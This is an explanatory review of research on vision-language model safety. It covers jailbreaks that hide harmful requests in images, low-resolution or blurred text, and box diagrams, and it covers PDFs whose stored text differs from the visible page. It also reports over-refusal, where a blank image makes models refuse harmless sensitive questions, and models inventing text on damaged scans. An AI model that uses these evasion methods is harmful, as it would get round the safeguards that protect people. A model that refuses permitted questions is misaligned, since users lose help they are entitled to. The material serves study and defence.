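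A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Researchers use it to measure how strongly a prompt activates the model's tendency to refuse. Azulay and colleagues did this for Qwen3-VL-32B. In the later layers, harmful text activated the refusal direction most strongly and harmful images activated it less, as the hypothesis predicts. The replacement attacks produced a much weaker signal, but so did their text versions. Much of that drop therefore seems to come from disguising the request, whether in text or in an image.

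The team then checked what Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, inferred from 20 pictures before and after they replaced the dangerous object. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into word probabilities. After the replacement, words for the dangerous object were still likely in many later layers and became unlikely only near the output. Words for the harmless substitute were concentrated on the object itself, and words for the dangerous one on its surroundings.

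The model may therefore infer the danger from context without strongly activating its refusal direction. These results, which Azulay and colleagues call preliminary, come from two different models, and neither experiment shows that the weak activation caused the model to comply.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly what causes refusals by changing individual neurons. They set each candidate neuron to its average activation on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin a refusal. Because other neurons can take over when some are silenced, they repeated the search after silencing those they had already found. In each of the ten models, they found 48 to 130 neurons that drive refusals of harmful text, fewer than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine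 neurons per model.

Silencing the neurons that models use to refuse text prompts also weakened refusals when the prompt included an image. Models therefore seem to rely partly on the same neurons to refuse both kinds of prompt. This would explain why they refuse harmful words in an image more reliably than harmful scenes, because words can activate those neurons once the model has read them.

Two other experiments suggest that pictures often fail to activate a refusal mechanism that the model already has. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions taken from harmful text made Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B more likely to refuse risky combinations of image and text that they had previously answered. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that directions taken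 from text increase refusals of unsafe images, without any image examples. But using the directions at the layers where they worked best could also make models refuse safe images.

Azulay and colleagues recommend checking the model's answer instead, because a harmful answer is ordinary text however the request was encoded. In their test, a small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters flagged most of the harmful answers to the visual cipher and few of the refusals. They claim in the lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that this closes most of the gap. The published test covers only the cipher, so that claim is too broad for now.

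### Red teamers who did slightly better with text

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), a study from the data-annotation company Appen, found that text-only attacks were slightly more effective overall than attacks with an image. Twenty-six experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its failures, wrote 726 prompts, half text-only and half with an image, and sent each to four models. Seventeen annotators rated the 2,904 answers on a five-point scale of harm.

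The reported success rates were 35% for text and 31% for prompts with images, but some models showed much larger differences, in opposite directions. GPT-4o's rate was 30% with text and 8% with images, while Qwen VL Plus's was 32% with text and 45% with images.

This study is a weak test of whether safety training on text carries over to pictures, because only 152 of its 363 image prompts put harmful content in the image. The other 211 paired a harmless image with a harmful typed request, which the model should recognise from its safety training.

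The pairs were also loosely matched. In one example, both versions ask for the same private information about a singer, but the text version names her while the image version shows her photograph. A model that can't or won't identify her from the photograph would have trouble answering, even if it missed the harmful intent.

In February 2026, the team reported results for the same prompts on newer models from the same four developers:

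| Success rate (%) | Older model, with image | Older model, text only | Newer model, with image | Newer model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 8 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61 | 64 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 45 | 32 | 35 | 33 |

Text kept a clear advantage only on Pixtral Large. On the other three newer models, the two kinds of prompt were within two points of each other. The earlier advantage for text therefore does not hold consistently across vision-language models.

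Refusals explain much of the change on OpenAI's models. The team estimates that GPT-4o gave a standard refusal to 83% of the image prompts but 40% of the text prompts. GPT-5 almost never gave a standard refusal to either kind and usually engaged with the prompt in a harmless way.

### Why adding an image can increase refusals

GPT-4o's extra refusals might seem to show that it recognised harm in the images, but an image with no content can also make a model refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank image to typed requests and left the text unchanged. They tested harmless questions that sound risky, such as questions about privacy or self-harm:

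| Refusals of harmless questions (%) | Text only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 13 |

The blank image also lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, so it made the models somewhat safer but much less useful for innocent questions about sensitive topics. Telling the first three models in the table to ignore the image reduced the increase in refusals by only 6 to 12 points.

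On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, a large blank image raised refusals from 54% to 86%, while harmless filler text with about the same number of tokens left them at 54%. The longer input therefore doesn't seem to be the cause of the increase. Three other open models showed no such increase, so the effect depends on the model.

This could explain why GPT-4o resisted image prompts better, since most of them paired harmful typed text with a harmless image. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested the smaller GPT-4o mini and used images without content. But their result shows how a model can refuse more often whenever it receives an image and still fail to detect harmful intent in the image. Comparing text prompts with image prompts measures both effects together, and adding a blank image to the text version would help separate them.

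### The two success rates measure different things

The Appen team's published success rates match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful". One annotator who finds an answer mildly harmful therefore raises the rate, even if others disagree. Azulay and colleagues instead require a clear, useful answer to the harmful request, but they give each attack five chances.

Both choices can change a comparison. By the Appen team's measure, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o: attacks succeeded 27% of the time overall, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. When only ratings of "very" or "extremely" harmful were counted, GPT-5 did better, with 5.5% compared with 9.4%. The annotators also differed between the two rounds. The higher success rate for text attacks in the 2025 study is less sensitive to the threshold. By the stricter measure, the rates were still 19% for text and 16% for prompts with images.

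Whether text or pictures look more dangerous can depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. With one attempt per request, text replacement on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 6.1% of the time in text and 3.6% in pictures. With five attempts, it succeeded 8.1% of the time in text and 12.9% in pictures.

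## What changes when a page or PDF is hard to read?

In some tests, models refused harmful requests less often as the text became smaller or blurrier. A model can't comply with a request it can't read, but in these tests the attacks failed only when the text was close to illegible.

### Why models often receive low-resolution pages

A page loses detail when someone scans it at low resolution, an application compresses it, or a service shrinks it to fit a limit. Anthropic suggests downsampling the images embedded in large PDFs. Claude's standard limit reduces an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch (DPI) to about 112 DPI, and OpenAI's "low" setting for GPT-6 Astra would reduce it to about 44 DPI.

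Developers also render text as small images to save tokens. DeepSeek-OCR and Glyph, two systems from 2025, turn long texts into page images because an image can use fewer tokens than the same words would as text. As a rough comparison, Anthropic estimates that a typical PDF page uses 1,500 to 3,000 tokens as text, while Gemini uses 560 visual tokens for a page image by default. Packing more words into each image saves more tokens but makes the words harder to read.

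### The same prompts at nine resolutions

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, tested how this practice affects refusals. They collected harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and a third set, removed near-duplicates and put each remaining request into a role-play jailbreak template, making 770 prompts. They typeset the prompts in 9-point Helvetica, following Glyph's settings, and cropped each image to the edges of the text. They rendered every prompt at nine resolutions from 15 to 300 DPI, giving 6,930 images. Nine points is an eighth of an inch, so the type is 7.5 pixels high at 60 DPI and 37.5 pixels high at 300.

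The typed instruction was only to answer the question in the picture. Three language models judged each answer as safe or unsafe, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases where they disagreed. The team also asked each tested model to transcribe the images, to measure how much it could read.

At 15 DPI, no model complied more than 0.8% of the time. The other results were:

| ASR (%) | Typed | 30 DPI | 45 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
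|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 30.1 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 25.8 | 40.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 15.5 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 31.8 | 41.7 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 49.2 | 48.1 |
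| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 54.4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 35.2 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 50.9 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.7 | 24.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 46.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example. It never complied with the typed prompts or the sharpest images, so a test that used only typed text would have measured a success rate of zero. But it complied with 42.9% of the images at 60 DPI, where it still transcribed 89% of the words correctly. It almost never complied at 30 DPI, where it transcribed only 44% of the words, or at 150 DPI, where it transcribed 99%.

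Song and colleagues call the range from about 45 to 150 DPI the "attack comfort zone" and describe the rise and fall as a consistent inverted U. The pattern is strong on seven of the ten models. On Gemini, GLM-4.5V and Intern-S1, the peak is only 5 to 9 points above the result at 300 DPI. Nearly all the rates for GLM-4.5V and Intern-S1 are multiples of 1/120, which suggests these two models received 120 prompts rather than 770, so their small peaks could be due to chance. The lower boundary also varies by model. At 30 DPI, which Song and colleagues treat as too coarse for an attack to work, six of the models complied with 25% to 81% of the prompts.

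Low resolution seems to help a jailbreak template much more than it helps a plain request. Without the template, the success rate rose from 3.5% on sharp images to 9.2% on degraded ones for Doubao, and from 3.1% to 11.7% for Qwen3-VL. With it, the rate on degraded images reached 47.1% for Doubao and 67.4% for Qwen3-VL. The effect extends to Chinese prompts, which succeeded more often at the lower resolutions, by 21 points on GPT-4.1 and 27 on Qwen3-VL.

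An ordinary upload can fall within the affected range. An A4 page that a service has shrunk to 112 DPI is close to the 120 DPI at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 11.4% of the time. Results may differ for a full page of mixed text rather than a tightly cropped prompt, and for newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude 5, which the tests don't include.

### Blur matters much more than noise

The team also degraded sharp 300 DPI images in six other ways:

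| ASR (%) | Doubao | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No degradation | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Blur | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| Parts of the text covered | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Coarse blocks (mosaic) | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Warped text | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| Stray lines and grids | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Random noise | 9.5 | 12.9 |

Song and colleagues report these changes as relative increases, so the 171% increase in Doubao's rate under noise is a rise of six percentage points. Only blur has an effect comparable to low resolution. The team used several strengths of each condition, but the table gives only one rate per condition, so a peak at one strength might not show. Qwen3-VL's rate without degradation is also far below the 35.1% that Qwen3-VL-235B had at 300 DPI in the main test, which suggests the two experiments used different prompts or different versions of the model.

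### Another team found no peak

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, a study from Cisco, tested 1,000 existing jailbreak prompts at twelve font sizes. One of their four models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two studies can be compared by converting Song and colleagues' resolutions to font sizes:

| Font size in pixels (Song and colleagues) | ASR (%) | Nearest font size (Balakrishnan and colleagues) | ASR (%) |
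|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 30.1 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 7.5 | 42.9 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 11.3 | 36.1 | 12 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 11.4 | 16 | 17.4 |
| 18.8 | 0.1 | 18 | 17.8 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 24 | 16.7 |

In the Cisco tests, the attack success rate rises until the text becomes readable and then stays level. The highest rate on Claude was 21.6%, at 10 pixels, which is at most a slight peak. GPT-4o, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL-4B show the same pattern.

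Blur didn't weaken refusals in these tests either. Balakrishnan and colleagues heavily blurred 20-pixel text, using a spread of a quarter of the font size. This was within the range Song and colleagues used, but it lowered the attack success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 43.4% to 25.2% on Qwen3-VL-4B. Random noise made little difference, and rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate on Claude.

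The team also measured the distance between each image's embedding and the embedding of the same words as text. Across the twelve font sizes, attacks succeeded more often when this distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. This fits the idea that an attack works once the model can read it, but the smallest sizes probably account for most of the correlation. Between 12 and 28 pixels, the distance kept falling while the success rate against Claude hardly changed.

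Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The Cisco team used a mixture of jailbreaks, 46.6% of which already worked on Claude as typed text, whereas Song and colleagues' template never did. The Cisco images also had a white canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of a tight crop. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) found that one attack on the open model Gemma-3-4B succeeded 60% of the time with white padding around its pictures, and 41% in a version without it. The two teams also used different methods to judge the answers.

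### Does reading leave too little capacity for safety?

Song and colleagues attribute their results to "cognitive overload". On this view, deciphering degraded text takes up attention the model would otherwise use to check whether the request is harmful. They compare this to a person having to sound out a pun before noticing what it means.

The researchers' main evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained one probe per layer to separate 120 harmful typed texts from 120 harmless ones, then applied the probes to images. The probes detected harmful content in sharp images in the early layers, but in degraded images only in deeper layers. Earlier research had linked refusals to the early layers, so harmful meaning that emerges later might not trigger a refusal.

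The delay is informative, but it could occur without any competition for attention. A model has to recognize a blurred word before it can represent the word as harmful, so that representation would appear late even if the model had spare capacity. Weaker recognition of the harmful words could therefore be a simpler explanation for the same result.

The transcription scores don't rule out poor recognition of the harmful words, because they average over the whole prompt. Most of each prompt is a template, with only a few words expressing the actual request. A model could transcribe 89% of the words and still miss the one that matters, particularly as it can guess much of the template from context. PaddleOCR, an independent text-recognition program, read only 66% of the words in the degraded images. A useful experiment would be to blur the template but keep the harmful words sharp. Refusals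 should still weaken if the cause is overload, but not if it is poor recognition of the harmful words.

Song and colleagues ruled out the number of visual tokens as the cause. Smaller images produce fewer tokens, which might give the model less room to process them. The team padded the degraded images to the size of the sharp ones, which raised the token count about tenfold on Doubao and eightfold on Qwen3-VL. The success rate barely changed, at 42.1% on Doubao and 69.4% on Qwen3-VL.

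Unfamiliarity is harder to rule out as an explanation, since safety training may have included few blurred pages. As evidence against this, the team shows a t-SNE plot in which images at 45 to 90 DPI mix with those at 150 to 200 DPI, while the illegible ones form separate groups. But as with FigStep, a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the model's full activations. The probes also show that the model processes degraded and sharp images differently in its early layers.

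Judging errors could also inflate the peak. The published judging prompt contains the model's answer but not the request, so if a model misreads a request and answers a different question about hacking, the judges may rate the answer unsafe even though it is useless for the original purpose. The judges also count a cooperative attitude towards a harmful request as unsafe, and the template asks the model to open with agreement. Such errors would be most common at intermediate resolutions, where the model can read enough to answer but not enough to answer correctly. Human reviewers agreed with the judges on all 200 answers they checked, but they also rated only safety. The judge in the Cisco study received the harmful intent along with the answer, which may be one reason that study found no peak.

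Judging is unlikely to explain all of the results. Switching judges changed success rates by up to 18 points in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, but the rise on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 43 points. The increases of about 5 to 10 points from noise or warping are small enough to be in doubt. Refusals probably do drop at low resolution for some models and prompts, but the evidence that overload causes this is weak.

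### StructBreak and the limit set by legibility

*StructBreak* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related kind of overload for sharp images. The attack converts a harmful request into a diagram of about 40 connected boxes and adds a harmless typed instruction to analyse it. With up to three attempts for each of 100 requests, it succeeded 82% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% to 97% on five other models. It had an advantage over the methods it was compared with, because the researchers revised the diagrams after failed attempts on three of these models.

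They measure the load of a diagram as

*C* = |*E*| · log₂|*V*|

where |*E*| is the number of connections and |*V*| the number of boxes. On GPT-5, the success rate was 43% for diagrams with *C* up to 20, 58% between 20 and 40, and about 95% above 40. A diagram with 12 boxes and 12 connections already scores 43, so the supposed breaking point is low for a model that can analyse complicated charts. One with 40 of each scores 213 but works no better. On Claude, reducing the diagrams to at most ten boxes raised success from 80% to 100%, which is the opposite of what overload predicts. A diagram may work mainly because it disguises the request.

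In two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, Luo and colleagues also found that the diagrams drew attention away from the system prompt, where developers put safety instructions. But StructBreak succeeded only 16% of the time on the Llama model, so drawing attention away from the system prompt isn't enough to cause a jailbreak.

The resolution test is more straightforward. The team normally rendered its diagrams at a scale of 2. On 50 requests, it also tried scales of 0.5 and 0.3, which are 25% and 15% of the normal width and height:

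| ASR (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal size | 96 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| Scale 0.5 | 72 | 88 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 94 |
| Scale 0.3 | 36 | 42 | 42 | 36 | 12 | 56 |

At the smallest size, the success rate fell by 44 to 68 points. Luo and colleagues say that the small size interrupts the overload, but the models' inability to read the question would be enough to explain the drop. The attack didn't improve at any intermediate size either. Most models' rates at normal size left little room for an increase, but Claude's could have risen by 20 points and instead fell by 30 at a scale of 0.5.

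### Transcribing first, then judging

Song and colleagues tried to restore refusals with a longer instruction. It asks the model to transcribe the image exactly, then assess whether the transcript is harmful, and refuse if it is. They write the intended process as

*P*(*R*, *S*, *T* | *I*) = *P*(*T* | *I*) · *P*(*S* | *T*) · *P*(*R* | *S*, *T*)

where *I* is the image, *T* the transcript, *S* the safety assessment and *R* the response. According to this formula, the assessment depends only on the transcript. In practice, the model does all three steps in one answer and still has the image in its input, so nothing forces it to ignore the image. A developer could enforce the separation by sending the transcript alone to a second model.

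The instruction lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 67.4% to about 4%. On 300 harmless document questions, it caused no false refusals by Qwen3-VL, Doubao or GPT-4.1. It also made answers more accurate. On a 0-to-1 scale of how closely an answer matches the correct text, GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.39 to 0.55. But the average output became slightly more than twice as long.

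The false-refusal result is encouraging for ordinary paperwork. It is weaker evidence about harmless questions that sound risky, such as one about a medicine overdose, because the researchers screened the documents to exclude harmful instructions. A blank image alone made some models refuse such questions far more often.

The remedy's success is only weak evidence for the overload explanation. Qwen3-VL complied with 35.1% of the sharp images and 31.4% of the typed prompts, neither of which is hard to read. If the remedy only made the text easier to read, the compliance rate should have fallen to about that level. It fell to 4%, so much of the benefit must come from something else, most likely the explicit request to check for harm. Transcription would also help if the real problem were weak recognition of harmful words, because it turns them into text that the model can read normally.

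Separating these effects would require one test with the safety check but no transcription, and another with transcription but no safety check. In the closest comparison, Luo and colleagues told models to summarise an image's intent and judge its safety before answering. This lowered StructBreak's success rate by only 5 to 25 percentage points. The small drop might mean full transcription is important, or that harmful intent is harder to recognise in a diagram than in a paragraph. The test used only 20 requests, so a different outcome on one request would change the success rate by five percentage points.

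### Why some curves have a peak and others a plateau

It helps to split the success rate at a resolution *d* into two parts:

ASR(*d*) ≈ *r*(*d*) · *c*(*d*)

Here *r* is the chance that the model can read the request well enough to answer it, and *c* is the chance that it complies once it has read the request. This is a simplification, since a model can also guess or invent words it can't read, but it accounts for the different shapes.

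As resolution increases, *r* rises from zero to nearly one. If *c* stays the same, the success rate rises and then levels off, as it did in the Cisco tests. Intern-S1's success rate follows nearly the same pattern because the model complied with about 90% of the prompts whether they were typed or sharply rendered, so it had few refusals to begin with. StructBreak's results also fit a compliance rate that is high at every readable size.

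Attack success peaks only if the model complies more readily with text it can just about read. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, success was near zero at 30 DPI because *r* was low, reached 42.9% at 60 DPI, and returned to zero at 300 DPI because *c* was low. The rise is well established, since all three studies found that attacks become much less effective when the text is nearly illegible. The evidence for the fall comes mainly from Song and colleagues' experiment, and the Cisco results show that it doesn't appear with every set of prompts, even on the same model.

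### Page images are not PDF uploads

None of these three studies uploaded a PDF. Song and colleagues used PDF software to typeset their prompts but converted the result to images before any model received it. The models therefore had no stored text to read instead of the image.

Blurring a page may have much less effect when the PDF's text is intact, because the model normally also receives the extracted text, which includes a legible copy of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of Song and colleagues' prompts when they were given as legible text. It is a reasonable guess that it would still refuse if a blurred copy accompanied the text, but this is untested. A scan without stored text is much closer to the published experiments, because the model receives only the page image. Even then, a PDF and a separately uploaded image of the same page can reach the model at different resolutions.

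An attacker can also make a PDF's stored text differ from the visible page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested 25 ways of doing this with real PDF files on seven commercial services. For example, a PDF can contain a table that makes software extract the letter A wherever the page shows an R. Every service was affected by at least 12 of the methods, and the most vulnerable was affected by 21. The inserted text consisted of harmless false claims rather than jailbreaks, so the study doesn't show how models would handle a harmful request on a blurred page with innocent text stored behind it.

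Liu and Ming found that the software that prepares the file mattered more than the choice of model. One web service appeared to use only page images for short PDFs but to use extracted text for longer ones. On such a service, adding pages could change whether the model has to read a blurred request, so results from a one-page file may not apply to a long one.

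## Why do models report text or objects that are not there, and can this be provoked?

A vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the image and the text so far. When the image gives little information, the prediction depends more on what the language model has learned about typical documents and scenes. The answer can then include a plausible word, number or object that the image doesn't show. A bad scan can cause this by accident. Attackers can also make such errors more frequent, but most methods built for this don't let them choose the error.

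### A blurred digit on an invoice

Suppose an invoice lists four boxes of paper at 12.00 each, but a typing error has made the printed total 43.00. The second digit of the total is blurred and could be a 3 or an 8. Bayes' rule combines what the pixels show with what the rest of the invoice suggests:

P(digit | image, context) ∝ P(image | digit) · P(digit | context)

Since 4 × 12 = 48, assume that the context alone makes an 8 95% likely and a 3 5% likely. The result then depends on how much better the pixels fit a 3 than an 8:

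| Condition of the digit | How much better the pixels fit a 3 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1,000 times | 98% | 2% |
| Blurred | 2 times | 10% | 90% |
| Completely covered | No difference | 5% | 95% |

The blurred pixels still fit a 3 better than an 8, but the model reports an 8 with 90% confidence. If a stain hides the digit completely, its confidence rises to 95%. A real model doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the example shows how a model can be confident about a digit that isn't visible.

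Guesses like this are often useful, because most invoices add up. *Hawkeye* relies on context to read illegible text, which could help people with impaired vision. But an accountant checking the invoice for mistakes needs to know what it says, and the guess hides the mistake. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that common reading tests consist mostly of clean, modern pages. Higher scores on these tests may therefore partly reflect better guessing.

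### Models correct words that they should copy

When a model misreads a blurry word, the cause could be poor visual recognition or a bias toward likely words. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, an Amazon study by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, separated the two by using sharp text with altered spelling. The researchers changed some of the longer words in 1,706 documents in one of three ways. They replaced the word with a random string, scrambled its letters but kept the first and last in place ("standard" became "sdanartd"), or substituted similar-looking letters ("stsnbard"). They then asked each model to convert the page to formatted text without adding anything.

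The table shows how the changes affected word-level F1 on pages from scientific papers. F1 combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the page's words that the model found. Tesseract is a traditional optical character recognition (OCR) program, which converts page images into text. DeepSeek-OCR 2, MinerU 2.5, PaddleOCR-VL and GLM-OCR are vision-language models specialised for OCR.

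| Change in F1 (points) | Random letters | Scrambled letters | Similar-looking letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −9.9 | −11.4 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −1.9 | −6.5 | −12.4 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| MinerU 2.5 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −7.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | +0.4 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| GLM-OCR | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Tesseract | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Qwen3-VL-235B copied random strings almost as well as ordinary words, so it could recognize the letters. It did much worse, by 12.4 points, when the altered words still resembled real ones. About one word in eight on these pages was altered, so the drop suggests that the model got most of them wrong. Tesseract's scores barely changed, which confirms that the text was legible.

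The errors also suggest that models' expectations about likely words influence what they report. When Qwen3-VL-235B misread altered text, it wrote the original, correctly spelled word for 80% of the misread words whose letters had been replaced with similar-looking ones, 69% of the misread scrambled words, and below 1% of the misread random strings.

Lee and colleagues conclude that such rewriting is a fundamental characteristic of vision-language models. The specialised models also make this kind of error, but GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL make far fewer, so training can reduce the problem. The researchers didn't include closed models or test whether an explicit instruction to keep spelling mistakes would help.

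### Training a model to leave gaps

A model has little incentive to leave a gap for text it can't read if its training never rewards gaps. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a gap earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Guessing then raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. With a penalty of four points, the threshold is 80%, and the model would still report the 8 on the invoice. The model also needs to learn to tell whether a character is visible, because context can make it confident about a hidden one.

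In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models not to guess at characters they cannot read. Their test, KIE-HVQA, contains 400 questions about receipts, identity cards and other documents with parts of the answers blurred or covered. It divides characters into clear ones, damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and unreadable ones. The model should report the first two groups and leave a space for each unreadable character. In one example, the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "t" and "i" are completely hidden, so the right answer is "Beau" and "ful" with two spaces between them.

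The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. It first learned from worked examples that reason about which characters are visible. In the second stage, the model generated a group of answers to each question, and a formula gave each answer a reward *r*ᵢ for its clear characters, its unclear characters and its final text. The training then used the relative score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

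to make better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

| Score (%) | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Trained 7B model, first stage | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Trained 7B model, both stages | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

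He, Zhang and colleagues describe the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". That name is misleading, because the score is not the share of answers without invented characters. It measures how closely two strings match:

score = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string)

The edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. A model that ignored the gap and wrote "Beautiful" would get two of the nine characters wrong, so its final answer would still score 78%.

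The lead may also exaggerate the difference in reading ability. GPT-4o scored only 22.8% on clear characters, although it did nearly as well as the trained model on ordinary document questions. The test asks models to sort characters by visibility, and GPT-4o probably lost many points because it hadn't been trained to do this. The trained model had, and its training also included receipts from one of the collections used in the test. Its lead over GPT-4o was 31 points on those receipts but 14.5 on identity cards. The improvement over the original 7B Qwen model is also uncertain, because that model's row in the published results is identical to the 72B version's.

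The experiment still gives evidence about what to reward. The model scored 57.3% on unclear characters after the first stage. Rewarding only clear characters in the second stage lowered that score to 44.2%, while rewarding all three parts raised it to 61.3%. Learning to leave gaps didn't noticeably harm normal reading, as scores on ordinary reading tests stayed within two points of the original model's.

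### Do models know when they can't see enough?

*Seeing is Believing?* tested models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5 invents text when reading a damaged document. The nearest result for current models comes from *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), which asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose as images got worse, then measured the actual loss. The tasks included reading text and chart values at resolutions down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and with several levels of blur, compression and noise.

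The average accuracy loss of the other models predicted nearly every open model's loss better than the model's own prediction did. The closed models predicted their losses better than the open ones did, but no better than this average. The predictions weren't always overconfident, since in some conditions most of the open models expected their accuracy to fall much further than it did. So when a user asks a model in advance whether it will cope with a bad scan, the answer isn't very reliable.

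Open models don't reliably warn the user while answering either. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), two Qwen models and a LLaVA model answered questions about increasingly blurred images. Many of their answers stayed the same through all seven levels of blur, even when the outlines of objects had disappeared. Some of those questions may not require much visual detail, so an unchanged answer can still be right, but it can't be based on detail the image no longer contains.

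Misleading text makes blur much more harmful. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) gave four open models an image together with retrieved documents, some of which looked relevant but were wrong. The models were 92.5% to 94.2% accurate on clean inputs, but only 41.3% to 59.9% accurate when blur was combined with the misleading documents. Moderate blur alone lowered accuracy much less. We would expect this from the invoice example, because a false document shifts the model's expectations and blur removes the evidence that would correct them. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, differing from their accuracy by an average of 16 to 30 percentage points.

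### What MMDT's low scores do and don't measure

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of trustworthiness, has questions about images with contradictory, distorted or complex text. Other questions include misleading statements, for example about an object that isn't in the picture.

| Accuracy (%) | Difficult ordinary images | Contradictory or distorted text | Misleading statements |
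|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7 | 35.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Nova Pro | 28.5 | 26.2 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA | 16.1 | 14.4 | 34.2 |

Xu and colleagues used three other models to find the 500 hardest questions of each type, so these scores don't show how often the models hallucinate in normal use. The scores also don't show how much the added text lowered accuracy. GPT-4o scored lower on ordinary images without added text than on images with contradictory or distorted text, so choosing hard questions could alone account for the low accuracy. Measuring the effect of the text would require asking the same questions with and without it.

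Nova Pro did far better than GPT-4o with misleading statements but worse with contradictory or distorted text, which suggests that a model that resists one may not resist the other.

### Mirage in the Eyes and attention sinks

When a language model generates a token, it assigns each earlier token an attention weight that determines how much that token contributes. The weights add up to one. An attention sink is a token that receives an unusually large share of the weight from many later tokens. It is often a token that carries little meaning, such as a comma, a full stop or a word like "the".

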